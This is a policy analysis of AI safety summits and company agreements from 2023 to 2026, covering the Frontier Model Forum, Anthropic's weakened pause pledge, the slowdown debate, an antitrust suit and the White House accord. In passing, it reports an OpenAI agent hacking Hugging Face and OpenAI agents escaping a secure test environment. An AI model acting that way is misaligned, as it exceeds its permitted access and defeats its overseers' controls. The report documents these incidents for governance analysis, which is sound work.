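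A forum of two lets the countries whose companies lead AI development talk without having to satisfy 90 others, and discuss matters that neither would raise in front of a large audience. But it ends as soon as either country stops attending, because there are no other members to keep it going or persuade the absent one to return. By early October 2026 the dialogue had produced no published agreement on limits, so it was too early to tell whether it would do more than the summits.

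### Rivalry, elections and the meaning of safety

One common explanation for these fractures is rivalry between great powers. Each expects AI to bring economic and military advantages, and avoids rules that might let a rival take the lead. In the World Internet Conference report, a largely Chinese group of experts makes a version of this argument, blaming countries that use export controls and "technological blockades" to gain an advantage. They say this zero-sum thinking leaves less room for cooperation. They don't name the United States in that passage, though their footnotes cite studies of its export rules. They also mention that countries differ in wealth, priorities and capacity to govern AI.

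Rivalry between the United States and China explains the military summit well, but the safety summits less well. Both countries signed the texts at Bletchley and New Delhi. In Paris the United States refused a text that most of its closest allies had signed, and its argument was more with Europe than with China. Rivalry also doesn't explain why the two countries could agree to a direct dialogue in 2026. It seems to determine how far they will accept binding limits, but not which voluntary texts they will sign.

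Changes of government explain the timing in Paris much better. The United States refused to sign three weeks after a new president took office, and he had already cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety. In Britain, Sunak's Conservatives hosted the first summit and a Labour government refused the Paris text, though Labour had by then been in power for seven months. Elections can explain a break with earlier policy, but they don't explain why both countries signed in New Delhi, since neither changed government between the two summits.

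A third explanation is that governments use the word "safety" for different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. In each set of texts, they recorded which words appeared together within a moving 15-word window. They then calculated how strongly each word was associated with "safety", or with the Chinese *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

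Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. It compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance:

NPMI = ln[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the first word, p(y) the share that contain the second, and p(x, y) the share that contain both. Suppose "safety" appears in 10 percent of windows and "health" in 5 percent. By chance, both would appear in 0.5 percent. If they appear together in 2 percent, the score is ln 4 ÷ −ln 0.02, or about 0.35. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the words always appear together.

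| Texts | Strongest association | Second strongest | Guo and Zhang's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health (0.52) | Security (0.32) | AI is a product that needs a certificate |
| United States | Robustness (0.38) | Reliability (0.34) | AI is a system that engineers should improve |
| China | Stability (0.24) | Evaluation or testing (0.23) | AI is infrastructure that affects social order |

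Guo and Zhang conclude that the European, American and Chinese governments regulate different things when they regulate AI safety. European officials judge a system's safety by whether it meets standards for health and rights, American officials by how likely it is to fail in a particular use, and Chinese officials by its effect on social stability. Cooperation therefore breaks down when the governments try to apply a shared text, even if they all want to cooperate.

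The European result is well supported, because "health" appears in 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety". The American result has very little support, because "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows, and a single use of a word is enough to put it in 15 overlapping windows. Both associations therefore seem to come from one use of each word, probably in the same list. That isn't enough to show what the American government means by safety. The study also combines texts from 2023 to 2025, so it can't separate Biden's policy from Trump's.

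Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts may differ from what regulators do in practice, but their claim that technical adjustment alone cannot align the EU, US and Chinese systems goes further than their data support. The EU and the United States belong to the network of institutes, whose members have agreed on some testing methods. China isn't a member, so this doesn't show that all three could agree.

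The study's idea still explains why so many governments sign. All three signed at Bletchley and at New Delhi, and each could interpret the texts in its own way, as the socialist parties did with their resolutions against war before 1914. This room for interpretation makes a vague text easier to sign but harder to apply. It explains hollowing out better than abstention, and it can't explain why the United States signed in Seoul but not in Paris nine months later.

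| Question | China, Seoul | United States, Paris | United Kingdom, Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who left or refused? | China declined the ministers' statement | The new Trump administration | The Labour government |
| How far had it diverged? | It was outside the smaller group from 2023 | Far, but only since January 2025 | Little, by its own account |
| What was the trigger? | The ministers' statement | The Paris statement | The Paris statement |
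| What reason did it give? | Unclear | None at first; reportedly multilateralism, diversity and the environment | Too little on global governance and national security |
| Who followed? | Nobody clearly did | Possibly the United Kingdom | Nobody known |
| What became of the body? | China signed the next text | The next text suited the United States better, and it signed | It signed the next text |

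After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing bodies. But the series has continued. The Swiss government plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in the first half of 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, wants the Geneva summit to concentrate on international law and commonly accepted global rules. He also urged smaller countries to organise so that a few major powers don't control global AI governance. The United States rejects global governance of AI, and it signed the New Delhi text, which contained none. If the Swiss write even voluntary rules into the Geneva text, they will probably have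 to choose between those rules and an American signature.

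## Safety agreements among AI companies, 2023–2026

AI companies can promise one another, or the public, to test their models, share warnings or slow down without waiting for governments to agree on rules. Support for these promises can weaken in several ways. A company may refuse to join, as Meta did when it rejected the EU's code of practice in 2025. It may join and later weaken its own pledge, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Or it may leave, which has been the rarest of the three. The Frontier Model Forum, the main standing body of frontier developers, has no known departures.

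### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 and invited others to join, as Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reported. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its papers and announcements, lists no new members after that, up to the summer of 2026.

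The admission terms appear in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. A company must:

- show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale;
- publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for reducing them;
- have safety reviews that may delay or suspend a model's release;
- support independent research and outside evaluations;
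- take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

These terms keep out companies that reject the idea of frontier risk, so the members start with more in common than those of the Partnership on AI. But the terms don't specify how dangerous a model must be before a company holds it back, so each member decides that for itself.

The Forum develops best practices, supports research and helps members exchange information. Under the agreement of March 2025, members can share three kinds of information:

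- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to steal or tamper with a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership. The report is the Forum's own account and gives no figures, so readers can't tell how much members hold back.

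Members have also found a commercial use for the Forum. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using it to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor violates a model's terms of service by extracting its answers to improve the competitor's own model. The report relied on unnamed sources, but the Forum had published a paper on the subject six weeks earlier.

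The exchange of warnings helps explain why the Forum has held together. A company that left would lose access to the others' warnings, whereas in the stability example a company that leaves still benefits from the others' restraint. Membership is also cheap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* reports operating revenue of $3 million for 2025. If the six members had paid all of it equally, each would have paid $500,000, which is trivial for companies of their size.

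The Forum also asks little of its members beyond money and attendance. It deals mainly with severe risks, including chemical, biological and cyber threats, and the guidance in its papers is not binding. Members that disagree about copyright, regulation or how fast to develop AI can still share information about jailbreaks.

The Forum shows no sign of hollowing out by Gray's measure of activity. It published seven issue briefs and technical reports in 2024, eight in 2025 and seven in the first seven months of 2026. When the Meridian Institute, which ran the Forum's research fund, announced in 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over the fund. However, the Forum has never tried to make its members slow down, so its survival shows only that they can cooperate on things that suit them all.

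Other companies have organised separately. In July 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build free security tools. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Raj reports in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because leading American models blocked the work. The alliance argues that defenders need open models they can run themselves.

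OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the alliance's 37 founders. Their absence was not a split in the Forum, because Microsoft belongs to both bodies and no member had to leave one to join the other.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish safety policies before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each policy would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

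METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI had published only a draft, which it finished that August. By this count, the other eight signatories, including IBM, Samsung, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, had missed the deadline. They had made the same promise as the rest, though some had less to write about because they did not train the most capable models.

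It is much harder to judge whether a company kept its promise to stop than whether it published a policy, because each company set its own thresholds and assessed its own models. A company that never finds an intolerable risk keeps the promise without ever stopping, whether its models are safe or its thresholds are too high.

In 2023, companies agreed with President Biden's White House to test their models, share information and develop ways to identify AI-generated content. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* whether they would keep these commitments. Only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which doesn't show that either had dropped its commitments. But a company can let a voluntary promise to one government lapse under the next without announcing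 that it has withdrawn.

### The European code of practice

The EU's code, published in July 2025, explained how to comply with the AI Act, which from August 2025 imposed duties on every company offering general-purpose models in Europe. Signing the code was voluntary. Companies that signed could use it to show that they were complying, while the others had to show this in some other way.

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all three.

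Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was on the wrong path on AI, and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had already withheld an advanced model from the EU in 2024 because it considered the rules unpredictable, so its refusal looks more like a settled policy than a reaction to the final draft.

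xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter went too far. Its objection was narrower than Meta's, and the code's separate chapters let it endorse the safety rules without accepting the rest. With a single text, xAI might well have refused all of it.

Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI while warning that the code and the AI Act could slow AI in Europe, so unease about European regulation was not enough to make a company refuse. Meta refused to sign but stayed in the Frontier Model Forum, whose other members all signed.

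### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic sets out its safety promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions said the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The case for the change is that a pause by one company may not reduce the danger. If a less careful rival is close behind, it will soon release an equally powerful model, and the company that paused will have less money and influence to use for safety. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping while its competitors raced ahead. A pledge that the company doesn't expect to keep could also mislead the public.

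But under this condition, the pledge would not apply in a close race, when companies are most tempted to take risks, because no company would have a significant lead. Suppose a company is nine months ahead and considers any lead above three months significant. If it stops while its rival continues at full speed, the pledge will bind it for only six months. With a four-month lead, it would have to pause for only one month. If every company adopted the same policy, no more than one of them would ever have to stop.

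Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. A pledge to pause if rivals paused too would avoid some of these problems because it could bind several companies at once, but each would need a way to check that the others had paused.

The change was less abrupt than it looked. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic had already allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without similar safeguards. He welcomes conditional rules that a company publishes in advance, but points out that Anthropic's rule relaxes a commitment and does nothing to reduce harm if something goes wrong.

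Mengesha attributes such choices partly to free riding. He adds that companies prefer to keep their plans vague to preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. He proposes a public registry in which companies and government agencies would state what they would do in particular emergencies. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. This could make conditional pledges easier to compare and harder to abandon quietly.

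Anthropic weakened its pledge without leaving any coalition, and it did not care less about safety than its competitors did. Seven months later, its chief executive was calling on the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are consistent, and reflect the same aims, if Anthropic thinks restraint is worthwhile only when its rivals share it.

The new condition does sit badly with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for a company in a close race.

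### The dispute over slowing down

Employees raised the issue before their chief executives did. In July 2026, senior staff at several companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal for government help. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, after one of the company's researchers had resigned with a public warning about AI. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three parts to his plan:

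- Frontier developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops.
- Companies would agree on safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from democratic governments.
- The United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

Amodei thought an international ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach. He expected joint testing before release to be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, to be the hardest. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles without ending deterrence.

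Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Days earlier, OpenAI had said it would work with other frontier developers, with or without government support, and help determine when development should slow or stop. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Altman expected progress to remain rapid rather than halt, but thought it should be slower than it could be because safety work was worth the delay. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also said they agreed.

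Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown. According to ETV Bharat, he suggested it was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. In his view, a responsible company could hold back a product without an agreement.

Some evidence supports this. Later that month, the site that carried Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had paused training for a second time, after its agents escaped from a secure test environment. But a company that pauses to fix a fault in its own system expects to resume soon, whereas Amodei was worried about the speed of the whole industry, which no single company can control.

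Critics questioned the motives of those who wanted to slow down. The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reports a suspicion that Amodei and Altman were courting investors before selling shares to the public. OpenAI postponed its share sale beyond 2026 while it worked on safety. Anthropic went ahead with its sale in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The sale doesn't prove the critics right, since a company can want both safety and capital. Whether companies give evaluators access will be better evidence of their motives, because giving access is a burden on a company and outsiders can check whether it has done so.

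### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law restricts agreements that limit competition, and a joint slowdown could be one. Amodei acknowledged this in his essay and thought the government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. Altman said OpenAI didn't need an exemption to address safety. Both can be right, because a company may improve its own safety without permission but runs a legal risk if it agrees with rivals to slow down.

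Within a week, on 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (xAI's new name) and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will therefore get less for their money.

The plaintiffs cite the public replies to Amodei's essay as their main evidence of an agreement, and the employees' July statement as a sign that coordination had begun earlier. They accept that each company may slow down on its own and, according to Fortune, do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. They object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down.

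In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low prices would lead to unsafe work, but the Court held that it could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Safety alone would therefore be a weak defence for an agreement among AI companies to limit how fast they develop AI. A shared testing standard would be easier to defend, because it could improve products without limiting the pace of development.

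The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Several rivals can publicly endorse an idea without making a deal, and Altman specified no speed or date in his comments. The suit's claim about harm is also uncertain, since a subscriber might prefer a slower product that doesn't hack other companies.

Whatever the court decides, the suit gives companies a reason to avoid coordinating with one another. It didn't name Meta, which had publicly objected to a joint slowdown, so the legal risk falls on companies that try to cooperate, in addition to the customers they may lose. The plaintiffs accept unilateral action and regulation, but a company that acts alone faces the competitive pressure that the employees described, and regulation needs a willing government. Trump responded to the calls for restraint by posting that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

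### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four commitments:

1. Control and monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure they don't hack into other systems.
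2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Put an independent committee of the board in charge of overseeing all this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the agreement sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and creates no certification system. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

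The accord doesn't limit the pace of development, so the companies that wanted a slowdown and the one that opposed it could all sign. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This principle is much closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's, and Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as a significant step.

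AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter commentary, argues that the accord asked for less than its signatories had publicly demanded. It also suggests that they may have written rules they already meet, hoping that Congress would later impose the same rules on smaller rivals. The accord does say that turning its measures into law may make sense. But its requirements are so general that they would probably do little to keep out competitors unless lawmakers added expensive details.

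Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the accord lacked the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports contained in the Biden-era promises. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was no substitute for law. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that companies could pressure evaluators they employ or hire.

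The commission had opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It can generally act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory could still face legal trouble for falsely claiming to have passed an audit, though this is much weaker than a duty to pass one.

### The December deadlines

Officials met the six companies again on 3 December. CNA (2026), carrying a Reuters report, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) give these deadlines:

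| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a plan for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls in place; aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates resolve part of the criticism, because outsiders can now see whether a company is late. They also cast some doubt on AI Central's claim that every signatory already had all four layers, since a company with all four would not need until the end of the year to form a team and hire an auditor. But the companies still set their own minimum standards, and the board meeting is only an aim.

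The accord's signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, but two of them, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, were not on the Forum's published member lists. It is unclear whether they will join or just attend. Amazon and Microsoft were members of the Forum but did not sign the accord.

The accord also gives the Forum a harder job. Its members stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls, and a strict standard could embarrass a member that fails it. The Forum has held together partly because its guidance didn't threaten anyone. If its members write the audit standards by consensus, any one of them could insist on weak ones.

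Meanwhile, supporters of a slowdown were turning to legislation. thezvi reports in *AI #197*, a commentary from early December, that Amodei had published a second essay listing five things an AI law should include. California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories, and Representative Lori Trahan had updated her federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. A law could bind companies that refuse voluntary agreements, and companies would face less risk of antitrust suits if they were following a law rather than an agreement among themselves.

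According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed that companies publish their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of progress. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower scores are better. If companies could see one another's progress, they could more easily check whether everyone was keeping to a pacing agreement. However, the scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and divides it into words in the same way. They also cover only the first stage of training, so they would not reflect improvements a company made in later stages.

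### Refusals and weakened pledges

| Question | Seoul signatories, 2025 | Meta and the EU code, 2025 | xAI and the EU code, 2025 | Anthropic's pledge, 2026 | Meta and the slowdown, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who left or refused? | Eight of 20 had published no policy by March | Meta refused to sign | xAI refused two of three chapters | Nobody left; Anthropic weakened its pledge | Meta refused to support it |
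| How far had they diverged? | Unclear | Far from the regulators, since at least 2024 | Somewhat, over copyright and regulation | Little; its aims had not clearly changed | Far, on the need for joint limits |
| What was the trigger? | The Paris deadline | The final code | The final code | No single event known | Amodei's essay |
| What reason did they give? | No common reason known | Legal uncertainty; going beyond the act | Harm to innovation; copyright | A pause alone would not help | Companies can ensure safety themselves |
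| Who followed? | Not a sequence | xAI, in part | Nobody known | Nobody known | Nobody known |
| What became of the body or text? | It survived without enforcement | It took effect without Meta | It took effect | It survived with a weaker promise | Meta signed a later accord with no speed limit |

Meta refused the European code and the joint slowdown, both of which would have let others influence how it developed its models. It joined the Forum and accepted the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, all of which left it to set its own limits. A consistent preference for supervising itself explains these five decisions better than five separate disputes would. But that preference led Meta to refuse only when an agreement would have required it to give up some control, so an organiser could have predicted the refusals from the wording.

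Anthropic's record is harder to explain this way. It signed or supported all five, but it weakened the strictest promise it had made on its own. An organiser who looked only for outliers would have expected trouble from Meta but not from Anthropic, which was asking for the most restraint.
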